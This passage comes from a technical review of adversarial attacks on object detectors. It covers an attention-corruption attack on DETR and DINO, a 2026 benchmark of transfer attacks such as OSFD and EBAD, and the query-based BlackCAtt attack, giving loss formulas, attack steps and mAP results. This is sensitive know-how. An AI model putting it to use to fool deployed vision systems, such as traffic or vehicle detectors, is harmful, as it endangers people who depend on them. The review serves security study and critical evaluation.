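Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, made the collapse of attention the attacker's objective. They describe their attack as the first on object detectors to do this with an imperceptible perturbation. It has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and keep the detections with a confidence above 0.5. Every feature-map position inside one of these boxes counts as an object position.
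2. Record the rows of raw attention scores for the object positions, in every head of one encoder layer, normally the last.
3. Compute a corrupted target row z* from each recorded row z. The targets stay fixed from here on.
4. Run PGD on the image to bring the actual rows as close as possible to their targets.

The loss is the mean squared difference between actual and target scores, averaged over all heads and object positions. For a single row with S entries, it is

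L = (1/S) Σₛ (zₛ − z*ₛ)²

This formula doesn't include the detector's boxes or classes. The attacker uses them once, to find the object positions, and then ignores the detector's output, so the attacker can't choose the kind of error. TOG allows that choice, and AFOG has versions for vanishing and fabrication errors.

The attack computes its loss on the scores before the softmax because the gradients are much larger there. When a score changes, its weight a changes at a rate of a(1 − a). If 300 positions share the total weight equally, each has a weight of about 0.003, so the softmax shrinks the gradient about 300-fold. When Jayasundara and colleagues computed the loss on the weights instead, DETR-R50 scored 7.96 mAP with one of their targets and 7.45 with another, compared with 0.97 and 1.28 with the raw scores.

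### The four corruption targets

Each target destroys a different property of the row. Suppose a position on a dog's head has a row of only four scores: 4 for the head, 3 for the dog's body, 2 for the grass and 1 for the sky. The softmax gives the head 64% of the weight and the body 24%.

- **Dispersion** sets every score to 0. All four places get equal weight, so every object position in the image receives the same average of the whole scene.
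- **Re-ranking** subtracts each score from the highest score in the row. This reverses the order, and the sky gets the largest weight.
- **Permutation** shuffles the scores at random. The weights keep their sizes but move to different places.
- **Peak-suppression** gives the highest score to the place that had the lowest, and sets all other scores to the row's minimum.

| Target | Scores (head, body, grass, sky) | Weights in % |
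|---|---|---|
| None (clean row) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 64, 24, 9, 3 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 9, 24, 64 |
| Permutation (one possible shuffle) | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 9, 3, 64, 24 |
| Peak-suppression | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 87 |

With dispersion, PGD is driven to lower the scores as a whole as well as to change the weights. Lowering every score equally has no effect on the weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A row of four 2.5s gives the same equal weights as a row of four zeros, but the clean row's squared error is 7.5 against the zeros and only 1.25 against the 2.5s. It is unclear whether lowering the scores as a whole helps or hinders the attack.

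For DINO, the row contains only the scores of the sampled points, and the same four formulas apply. The objective does not include the points' locations, although these may move as the perturbation changes the features.

### Results on detectors the attacker knows

Jayasundara and colleagues used the 5,000 COCO validation images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. The table shows mAP for DETR-R50, which uses global attention, and DINO-Swin-L, a version of DINO with a large Swin transformer backbone.

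| Attack | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise within the same budget | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Permutation | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| AFOG | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Dispersion | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Peak-suppression | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Re-ranking | 1.28 | 1.44 |

All four targets beat AFOG on DETR-R50, and three of them beat it on DINO-Swin-L. The headline figures are 0.97 on DETR-R50, from dispersion, and 1.44 on DINO-Swin-L, from re-ranking. Each is the best of the four targets' results on the test images. An attacker who had chosen dispersion in advance would have left DINO-Swin-L at 4.73.

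Jayasundara and colleagues tested only dispersion on six more detectors. They compared it with standard AFOG but not with AFOG's vanishing variant. The AFOG paper reports the variant's results on the same detectors, and including them changes the ranking.

| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V (vanishing) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
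| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion is clearly the strongest attack against DETR's global attention, but AFOG-V does more damage than dispersion against DINO's deformable attention with all six backbones. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L, by 1.44 to 2.4, and might also do so on the other five, but the paper has no results for them. For now, the evidence that attention is a better target than the detector's output is strong for DETR and weak for DINO.

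The version with EVA, a vision model with over a billion parameters, keeps the most accuracy under dispersion, but its size gives little protection. Dispersion still cuts its mAP by 81%, from 62.1 to 11.56, and AFOG-V cuts it to 4.1.

Most of the other comparisons in the paper are weak evidence about the method. Jayasundara and colleagues list ten earlier attacks besides AFOG, with scores on DETR-R50 from 6.0 to 34.9 mAP. They took these figures from the AFOG paper, which had collected them from earlier work. Seven of the ten are listed there as surrogate attacks, so they did not have the same access to the target's gradients. DAG's 28.6 mAP, for example, comes from an attack built on another detector and transferred. The budgets range up to 0.078, about 20 levels, and one attack uses a visible patch, which has no comparable budget. Only AFOG had the same access, budget and number of steps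 as the paper's method.

A test with smaller budgets gives the strongest evidence against the claim that detectors resist tiny changes. With changes of at most 2 levels per pixel value, a quarter of the usual budget, the attention attack still left DETR-R50 with a lower mAP than AFOG did with all 8. Such a perturbation is much fainter, with a PSNR of at least 42 dB, compared with about 30 dB for a change of 8 levels everywhere. The attack also beat AFOG with five steps instead of ten. If the attacker has the parameters, the claim is false for DETR, and a transformer design is no defence.

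### Is attention the weak point?

Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in attention itself, because four very different targets all cause detection to collapse while random noise does not. Their results could also have another explanation. Because the attacker can change only the image, the perturbation passes through the backbone and the earlier encoder layers before it reaches the scores in the last one, and it may damage the features on the way. Any objective that pushes the last layer far from its normal state might then have a similar effect.

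Jayasundara and colleagues targeted each of DETR-R50's six encoder layers with dispersion, first separately and then all together. The results for single layers are inconclusive.

| Encoder layer attacked | mAP after attack |
|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 3.60 |
| 2 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 7.36 |
| 4 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 2.57 |
| 6 (last) | 0.97 |
| All six together | 1.03 |

They attribute the strength of the attack on layer 6 to that layer feeding the decoder directly. But the five earlier layers have already exchanged information between positions, and layer 6 only adds to their result. Carion and colleagues trained a version of DETR with no encoder, and it lost only 3.9 points of AP. The comparison is imperfect because that network had learned to work without an encoder. Still, a fall from 42.1 to 0.97 seems too large to come from losing one layer's attention alone.

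A direct test would be to run the detector on an attacked image using the attention weights from the clean image. If this restored the detections, attention would be the cause. The paper reports no such test and leaves the question of how corrupted attention affects the predictions to future work. The practical danger is the same either way, but the answer matters for choosing a defence, because protecting the attention weights would achieve little if the features were already damaged.

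### Transfer and other untested conditions

Jayasundara and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of detectors, DETR-R50 and DINO-R50. Perturbations built on DETR-R50 cut DINO-R50 from 49.2 to 12.19 mAP, and those built on DINO-R50 cut DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 12.35. AFOG's perturbations transferred less well, leaving DINO-R50 at 17.81 and DETR-R50 at 13.20.

These are large falls for detectors that the attacker had not used, but both detectors in the pair have a ResNet-50 backbone, so a perturbation that disturbs the features of one may well disturb those of the other. The earlier experiments by Nazeri and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone is only part of the explanation. Their PGD perturbations, built on DETR-R50, lowered the AP of the other three versions of DETR slightly more than that of DETR-R50 itself. Faster R-CNN, which also has a ResNet-50 backbone, lost only 55% as much,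 or about 18 points. Neither paper tested a DINO with a transformer backbone as the target, the kind of detector that largely withstood transferred attacks in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

Jayasundara and colleagues reported no SSIM or LPIPS scores, so the perturbation budget is the only evidence that people would overlook the changes. They also did not test whether the perturbations still work after resizing or JPEG compression, or against any defence. The missing resizing test matters most because Winter and colleagues found that AFOG lost most of its effect when they returned the attacked images to their original size.

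## Transfer between detectors: the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues

An attacker who has a detector's parameters can reduce its accuracy to almost nothing, but the operator can keep the parameters secret. The attacker may still be able to submit images and adjust a perturbation according to the detector's outputs. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, write that this usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that repeated queries can expose the attacker. A perturbation that transfers from a surrogate detector needs no queries to the target, so whether imperceptible perturbations threaten systems with secret parameters depends largely on transfer.

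In earlier papers, DAG and TOG often did little damage to detectors they were not built for, while the attack on attention transferred well between DETR and a version of DINO with the same backbone. These papers used different images, budgets and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues at the French research organisation CEA published a benchmark that runs four attacks under the same conditions.

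### Detectors and measures

The benchmark covers seven public detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, DETR, DINO, FCOS, YOLOX and Mask R-CNN. FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, YOLOX is a newer member of the YOLO family, and Mask R-CNN is an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. DINO has a large Swin transformer backbone (Swin-L), and Mask R-CNN has a small one (Swin-T). The other five detectors have CNN backbones.

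The test images come from PASCAL VOC 2007, and a box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5, so the mAP figures are much higher than COCO's standard averages. Winter and colleagues added two measures to separate placement errors from classification errors. The first treats all classes as one, so it depends only on whether the boxes are in the right places. The second is the share of true objects for which the highest-scoring well-placed box also has the right class.

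Winter and colleagues chose recent attacks with public code and left out visible patches. No recent vanishing attack had public code, so the benchmark includes none. The attackers built their perturbations on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. DETR, FCOS, YOLOX and DINO served only as targets.

### OSFD: distorting the backbone's features

Ding, Chen and colleagues introduced OSFD (object-aware significant feature distortion) in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024). They reasoned that detectors differ most in the parts that turn features into boxes, while their backbones are often similar or identical. An attack on the backbone's features should therefore transfer better than an attack on the final output.

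These features are strong where there is an object and close to zero elsewhere. In each round, the attacker rotates or resizes the altered image at random, blurs it, and then changes the perturbation to increase

L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ( Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) )²

x is the clean image, x′ the altered one and T the random transformation. Fᵢⱼ is one of the Nᵢ feature values at stage i of the backbone, and k is a constant, set to 3 in the benchmark.

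Suppose that a feature on a dog has the value 10 in the clean image. The attacker has to move it away from 3 × 10 = 30, and because it starts at about 10, the attacker pushes it down. Just beside the dog, the clean value is 0, but the rotation may have moved part of the dog there and raised the value to 4. The attacker has to move this value away from 0, so it goes up. The dog's own features weaken, while its surroundings gain the strong features that normally indicate an object. The detector then loses the correct box and reports extra ones nearby.

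The random transformations matter because they stop the perturbation from depending on the exact position of every pixel. In tests by Ding and colleagues, perturbations built on YOLOv3 cut DETR's mAP from 62.3 to 11.1. When they replaced their own transformations with a more common set of random ones, DETR's mAP fell to 14.2. TOG, which attacks the detector's output, reduced it only to 37.0, even with the common transformations added to improve its transfer.

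### EBAD: balancing several surrogates

EBAD, the attack by Cai, Tan and Asif, uses PGD on a weighted sum of several surrogates' losses. Equal weights work badly because the losses have different scales. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's and dominated the sum. With equal weights and a budget of 10 levels, the attack succeeded on YOLOv3 in 91.5% of cases but on Faster R-CNN in only 27.9%.

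Cai and colleagues correct this by giving surrogate i the weight

αᵢ = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

where N is the number of surrogates. With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the sum. The attacker then tries the altered image on the target. If it fails, the attacker raises or lowers one weight, recomputes the perturbation and tries again, keeping the weights that give the lowest loss on the target.

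The attacker aims to make the detector assign a chosen class to one chosen object. With five queries and a budget of 10 levels, EBAD succeeded in 47% to 57% of cases on four CNN detectors and in 29.0% on DETR. With balanced weights that were not adjusted to the target, the rate on DETR was 12.2%. Winter and colleagues call EBAD a grey-box attack because the adjustment requires the value of the target's loss, which a deployed detector would not normally output.

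In the benchmark, however, the queries went to one of the surrogates and never to the detectors that served only as targets. The results for those detectors therefore measure only transfer, and they probably understate the damage EBAD would do if the attacker could read the target's loss.

### CAA: changing an object's context

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, use the fact that certain objects tend to appear together. Their attack, CAA, is also a mislabelling attack, but it changes more than the target object. The attacker uses statistics on which objects occur together, and at what sizes and positions, to pick "helper" objects that fit the false label. To make a detector label a boat as a car, for example, the attacker might also make it label a nearby bird as a traffic light. The theory is that detectors use context, so a consistent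 false scene is more likely to fool an unknown detector than a single false label. Cai, Xie and colleagues report success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than earlier attacks.

### Phantom Sponges: flooding duplicate removal

Phantom Sponges adds one universal perturbation to every image. The attacker trains it on a YOLO detector so that many candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold while overlapping as little as possible. NMS deletes only boxes that overlap, so it has many more boxes to compare but removes few of them. The attack is meant to slow the detector down and fill its output with nonexistent objects while keeping the real detections. The benchmark measures accuracy but not delay, so it doesn't test whether the attack slows the detector down.

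### How much accuracy each detector lost

The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost. CAA and EBAD ran with ε = 30, and the EBAD results are for the perturbations built with queries to YOLOv3. An asterisk marks a detector that the attacker used to build the perturbation.

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD built on YOLOv3 | OSFD built on Faster R-CNN | OSFD built on Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
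|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
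| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD transferred far better than the other attacks. Its perturbations built on YOLOv3 reduced YOLOX's mAP by 84.3%, to about 14. They did nearly as much damage to most unknown detectors as to YOLOv3, so keeping those detectors' parameters secret would have given little protection. CAA and EBAD did great damage to their own surrogate models but much less to newer detectors.

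Part of that gap comes from the attacks' aims. EBAD mainly changes labels. On YOLOv3, it lowered the measure of correct classes by 51.0% and the measure of box positions by only 19.5%. OSFD built on YOLOv3 lowered the position measure by about 90% or more on every detector except DINO. (The paper's table for these two measures gives Mask R-CNN exactly the same figures as FCOS in every column. This is almost certainly a copying error, so only the mAP figures are usable for Mask R-CNN.)

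DETR loses 18.4% under Phantom Sponges even though it has no NMS to flood, so the loss must have another cause. Some of it may simply come from a noisier picture, but the benchmark has no random-noise control to test this. When Nguyen and colleagues added random noise of up to 10 levels, DETR lost 5.5%, and the Phantom Sponges perturbation is much stronger than that noise.

The test images also made some of the attacks look stronger. Winter and colleagues found that retraining YOLOv3 on clean VOC photographs raised its mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. A detector trained on the kind of images it will process may therefore resist mislabelling better than the detectors in the benchmark did. The retraining barely helped against OSFD, where mAP rose from 6.6 to 8.3.

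On an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds to alter each image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that traffic monitoring requires at least ten frames per second. At that rate, 170 frames would pass while EBAD altered one. On such hardware, these three attacks suit stored images better than live video. Phantom Sponges requires no computation for each new image, but it lowered detectors' performance by at most 19.1%.

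### Does a transformer design prevent transfer?

The results of Winter and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that modern attacks show "a significant lack of transferability to transformer-based architectures". DETR, the original detection transformer, uses a transformer to predict boxes, yet it lost between 89.5% and 93.4% of its mAP under OSFD, about as much as the CNN detectors. CAA and EBAD also damaged DETR more than they damaged FCOS, a CNN detector with the same backbone. Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, Swin, lost 85.5% and 77.6% of its mAP to OSFD perturbations built on CNN detectors.

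The finding concerns one detector, DINO with Swin-L, and even there "lack of transferability" is too strong for OSFD. In their text, Winter and colleagues report that OSFD reduces DINO's mAP by 27.3%, but that figure is for perturbations built on YOLOv3. Perturbations built on Mask R-CNN reduce it by 40.2%, from 89.6 to about 54. The measure of correct classes fell by only 18.5%, so DINO kept more of its correct detections than the drop in mAP suggests. Many true objects still had a well-placed box with the right label, and the drop must come partly from false boxes with high scores. However, the measure of correct classes also counts boxes with very low confidence, which a deployed system would discard.

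A detector's clean accuracy predicts its loss under attack better than whether it is a CNN or a transformer. Among the six detectors that the attacker had not used, the loss under OSFD built on YOLOv3 falls steadily as clean mAP rises, from 92.6% for FCOS to 27.3% for DINO. YOLOX, a CNN, resisted CAA and EBAD better than Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, and far better than DETR. Six detectors are too few to establish a rule, and DINO's loss is so far below the trend among the other five that something else must protect it.

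One possible explanation for the resistance of DINO with Swin-L is that it differs from the surrogates. No attacker in the benchmark used DINO or any other detector with a Swin-L backbone as a surrogate, partly because the public code for EBAD, CAA and OSFD relies on older software that does not include DINO. The most similar surrogate, Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, produced the most damaging perturbations. Jayasundara and colleagues also found large transfer losses between DETR and a DINO with the same backbone, which supports this explanation. DINO with Swin-L collapses under white-box attacks, so its resistance in the benchmark may last only until attackers have a similar surrogate. Testing this would require building OSFD on one detector with a Swin-L backbone and running the attack against another.

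### Evidence from other transfer tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested EBAD on 26 detectors with a budget of 10 levels, again sending the queries to a different detector from most of those tested. The 26 included GLIP and Grounding DINO, which are trained on both images and text. With four CNN surrogates, DETR lost 25.5% of its mAP, but GLIP lost only 6% to 14% and Grounding DINO 6% to 9%. RTMDet, a recent family of CNN detectors, was almost as resistant, with losses of 10% to 12%. This again suggests that newer detectors resist transferred attacks better, whether or not they use transformers. Random noise of the same size reduced the mAP of these three families by 2% to 4%, so the attack did have some effect on them beyond that of noise.

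In the same experiments, each target lost more when one of the surrogates had the same type of backbone. With Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, and YOLOv3 as surrogates, DETR lost 16.6% and the Swin-T version of Grounding DINO lost 5.8%. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced Faster R-CNN with GLIP, which has a Swin-T backbone, DETR's loss fell to 12.5% and Grounding DINO's rose to 8.0%. Ding and colleagues found a more extreme case with OSFD, where perturbations built on VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, cut DETR from 62.3 to 0.1 mAP.

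A shared backbone does not guarantee better transfer, though. In a test with single surrogates, DETR lost 7.4% to perturbations built on Faster R-CNN with the same backbone and 8.2% to those built on a version of YOLOv3 with a different one. The attack was weak throughout that test. DETR lost only 8.0% even when it was its own surrogate, whereas ordinary PGD with the same budget can reduce its AP by more than three quarters. A small loss under EBAD is therefore poor evidence that a detector is robust.

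Nazeri and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from detection transformers to a CNN detector. Their transfer rate is the fall in AP on the target divided by the fall in AP on the detector used to build the attack. On COCO, with a budget of 10 levels, PGD transferred almost completely between versions of DETR, but its transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was only 51% to 55%. The single-step attack FGSM, with a step of about 13 levels, transferred to Faster R-CNN at a higher rate, 67% to 71%, and Nazeri and colleagues suggest it could be useful against unknown detectors.

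But the transfer rate can make a weak attack look more effective than a strong one. FGSM lowered DETR-R50's AP by only 12.7 points, and 67% of that loss transferred to Faster R-CNN. This amounts to 8.5 points, less than half the loss PGD caused, so PGD does more damage despite its lower rate. On the driving images of KITTI, PGD built on DETR-R50 had a transfer rate of 78% and lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by about 26 points, from 55. Transfer between the two designs is incomplete, but the losses are large enough to matter for a vehicle.

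The most striking transfer from a CNN to a transformer backbone comes from Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*. On COCO, perturbations built on YOLOv8x, the largest version of the widely used YOLOv8 detector, cut the mAP of a detector with a Swin-T backbone from 32.47 to 8.57. The attack follows the gradient of the detector's loss and changes only pixels inside the detected boxes. It uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, so sensitive pixels change more than others.

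This attack does not limit the change to each pixel value. The attacker can control the distortion by stopping when the correlation between the clean and altered images falls below a chosen level. In an example with a photograph of a bear, the correlation was 0.9996 after an attack on the smallest YOLOv8 and 0.9436 after an attack on YOLOv8x. A correlation of 0.9436 allows a lot of noise. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, it varies about 35% as much as the picture does. In a photograph whose brightness typically varies by 60 levels, that is about 21 levels of noise, or a PSNR of 22 dB, compared with 30 dB for a change of 8 levels to every value. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the noise needed to fool the larger versions is easier to see, so the perturbations that transferred best were also the most visible.

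Winter and colleagues also discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.5 before computing mAP. This lowers the clean scores and counts an object as missed even if the attack only reduced its confidence from 0.6 to 0.4. The result shows that a transformer backbone does not block transfer from a CNN, but a faint perturbation might not have transferred.

### Perturbations that fail after a small change

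Winter and colleagues excluded two more attacks from the benchmark because both worked only under narrow conditions. For one of these, TOG, they made the altered images using the YOLOv3 that comes with TOG's code, then tested them on another implementation of YOLOv3. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Version of TOG | TOG's own YOLOv3 | Another YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Untargeted | 1.9 | 59.5 |
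| Vanishing | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Fabrication | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Mislabelling, second-ranked class | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Mislabelling, last-ranked class | 16.4 | 69.7 |

Knowing the target's design is therefore not enough for TOG. The attacker also needs the same parameters and probably the same image preprocessing. A different input size alone can weaken the attack considerably. Chow and colleagues built TOG perturbations for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels, which reduced its mAP to 0.56 at that size. With the same perturbations, the mAP was 11.02 at 448 by 448 and 25.26 at 352 by 352. Both values are well below the 59.5 in the new test, so the different parameters probably matter more than input size.

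In the new test, most TOG variants were weak even on the detector they were built for. Chow and colleagues had reported 0.32 mAP for the vanishing attack on YOLOv3, while Winter and colleagues measured 17.2 and do not explain the difference.

The other excluded attack was AFOG, which Yahn and colleagues present as both effective and stealthy. Winter and colleagues ran it against DETR with full access to the parameters and a large budget of 30 levels, and it cut mAP from 80.3 on clean images to 13.2. When they scaled the attacked images back to their original size, mAP rose to 66.6, so only about a fifth of the loss remained.

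The reason is probably that AFOG computes its perturbation after the image has been scaled to a standard size, which detectors usually do before processing it. If a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels is enlarged to 1,067 by 800, the perturbation has about 4.5 pixels for every pixel in the original file. Shrinking the image back to its original size removes much of this fine detail, and enlarging it again doesn't restore it.

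This does not affect an attacker who can change the data inside the detection software after the scaling. One who has access only to the image file must compute the perturbation at the file's size and include the scaling step in the gradient, or accept the loss. The headline results of white-box attacks can therefore overstate the threat from someone who can only upload a picture.

OSFD also resizes images during the attack, but Winter and colleagues give no comparable figures for its effect before and after the images are returned to their original size. Because its resizing is random, OSFD should be less sensitive to this step than AFOG. Excluding AFOG also removed the only candidate built directly on a detection transformer, which further weakens the benchmark's conclusion about transformers as a group.

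### How visible the perturbations are

A perturbation that transfers is of limited use to a stealthy attacker if people can see it. Winter and colleagues measured visibility in four ways, including LPIPS, where a higher score means the image differs more from the original, and SSIM, where a higher score means it is more similar.

| Attack | Average L∞ (levels) | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
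| OSFD built on Faster R-CNN | 7 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD built on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

Winter and colleagues regard OSFD as the clearest proof that L∞ is a poor guide to visibility. Its L∞ of 7 levels is the lowest in the benchmark, but its LPIPS on YOLOv3 (0.19 in their text, 0.20 in their table) is nearly double EBAD's 0.11 at ε = 10.

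The comparison is flawed because Winter and colleagues measured OSFD's L∞ at the image size the attack uses, but its other scores after scaling the images back to their original size. VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels a side, so each contains at most 750,000 values. If none of these changes by more than 7 levels, the L2 norm can't exceed 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060, but the table lists 8,256. Scaling must therefore have changed some values by more than 7 levels, probably by blurring fine detail, and some of the LPIPS score comes from this. The score still describes what a viewer of the final image would see, but it can't show that a perturbation limited to 7 levels is more visible than one limited to 10.

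Other rows of the table show the same thing without this problem. CAA at ε = 10 has a higher L∞ than EBAD at ε = 30 (44 levels against 30) but a much lower LPIPS (0.13 against 0.40). Phantom Sponges has by far the highest L∞ but only a moderate LPIPS. A few strongly changed pixels are enough to raise L∞. The eight perturbations rank in nearly the same order by L2 as by LPIPS, and Winter and colleagues suggest that L2 might be a better budget for attacks meant to go unnoticed.

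Winter and colleagues inspected the images themselves and judged that people can hardly see perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2, while those above 0.3 leave visible traces. They did not test this with other viewers and say that a reliable threshold would require a separate study. By their rule, CAA and EBAD are visible at ε = 30, the setting used for the losses reported above. With the fainter version of CAA, at ε = 10, the losses were 23.9% for DETR, 3.8% for YOLOX and 0.7% for DINO.

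OSFD is the only attack in the benchmark that severely degrades unknown detectors at an LPIPS of around 0.2 or less. This LPIPS is an average with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a person might notice the change in some pictures and miss it in others. The perturbations built on Mask R-CNN, which degraded DINO the most, have no published visibility scores.

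## Attacks on few pixels, built from the detector's output alone: BlackCAtt

A transfer attack requires a surrogate that resembles the target. An attacker who has none can query the target instead. EBAD used a few queries to adjust a perturbation built on surrogates, but an attack can also rely on queries alone. BlackCAtt (Black-box Causal Attacks), which researchers at King's College London published in December 2025, uses queries to find the pixels a detection depends on and then alters only those.

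### What each query reveals

Some detection systems return only boxes and labels, while others add a confidence score for each box. Suppose a change to the image lowers a car's confidence from 0.90 to 0.85. An attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped and keeps it. An attacker who sees only boxes and labels may notice nothing until the confidence falls below the detector's threshold and the box disappears. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, write that most label-only attacks on classifiers need an impractical number of queries. But commercial vision services often return scores, according to Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*

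With scores, an attacker can replace gradients with random search. The best-known example is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed for classifiers:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each raising or lowering every colour value by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at random and reset the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour.
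3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the score moves in the right direction, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the attack proceeds.

Nearly every pixel ends up ε away from its original value.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, adapted this method to detectors and added their own, PRFA, which they describe as the first query attack on object detection. To keep the next-best box from replacing a suppressed one, PRFA perturbs whole rectangles around objects, several at a time, and gives the two halves of each square opposite signs. With a budget of about 13 levels and at most 4,000 queries per image, it cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on 100 COCO images from 51 to 21. Square Attack cut it to 28, and a method that uses queries to estimate the gradient cut it only to 49. Three attacks with access to the real gradient left between 1 and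 5, so hiding the gradient did give the detector some protection. PRFA's perturbations transferred better to ATSS, another CNN detector, cutting its mAP from 54 to 30, while those from the gradient attacks left it at 39 to 51.

### Finding the pixels behind a detection

BlackCAtt starts from what Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, call a minimal sufficient pixel set. If a neutral value covers the rest of the image, these pixels alone are enough for the detector to report the object, and no smaller part of the set will do. Computing such a set exactly is intractable, so they approximate it with a tool called ReX. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, describe how ReX works on classifiers:

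1. Divide the image into four parts, mask them in every combination, and query the model with each result.
2. Give each part a "responsibility" for the output. In the rule that *You Only Explain Once* (2023) sets out, a part that suffices alone gets 1, each part of a smallest sufficient set of five gets 1/5, and a part with no influence gets 0.
3. Split the responsible parts into smaller ones and test those in the same way.
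4. Start again from a different random division, 20 times by default, and combine the results into a map.
5. Begin with a fully masked image and reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original output returns.

BlackCAtt uses a version of ReX that also takes the bounding box into account. The search costs about 2,125 queries per image.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a fast descendant of DETR, on COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. At least part of the pixel set lay outside the object's box in 62% of the images with YOLOv11 and 63% with RT-DETR. The percentages for Faster R-CNN are unreliable because they add up to about 106. The part outside the box is usually small, though. When YOLOv11's confidence was above 0.91, an average of 94% of the set lay inside the box.

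A set of pixels can be sufficient for a detection without being necessary. If a detector can recognise a dog from its head alone or from its body alone, altering only the head will not hide the dog. BlackCAtt attacks only one sufficient set per object, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that undiscovered sets may explain some of its failures.

### Attacking with boxes and labels only

The first test blurred, shifted or brightened the pixel set, or added noise to it, in a single step. On YOLOv11, this hid the object in 7.8% of cases when the altered pixels were inside the box and in 3.3% when they were outside. Successful changes outside the box were smaller, averaging about 950 pixels compared with 3,000 inside.

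BlackCAtt improves on this with two search methods that don't need scores. The "blended" method adds the responsibility map for the object to a second map for the outcome "no detection" and ranks the pixels by the total. It tries noise on the part of the set outside the box, the part inside the box, and the whole set. It then weakens the noise and drops pixels as long as the attack still works.

The other method picks between 3 and 15 peaks in the responsibility map and fades the noise out around each. At pixel position u, it multiplies the noise by

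P(u) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp( −‖u − pᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ² )

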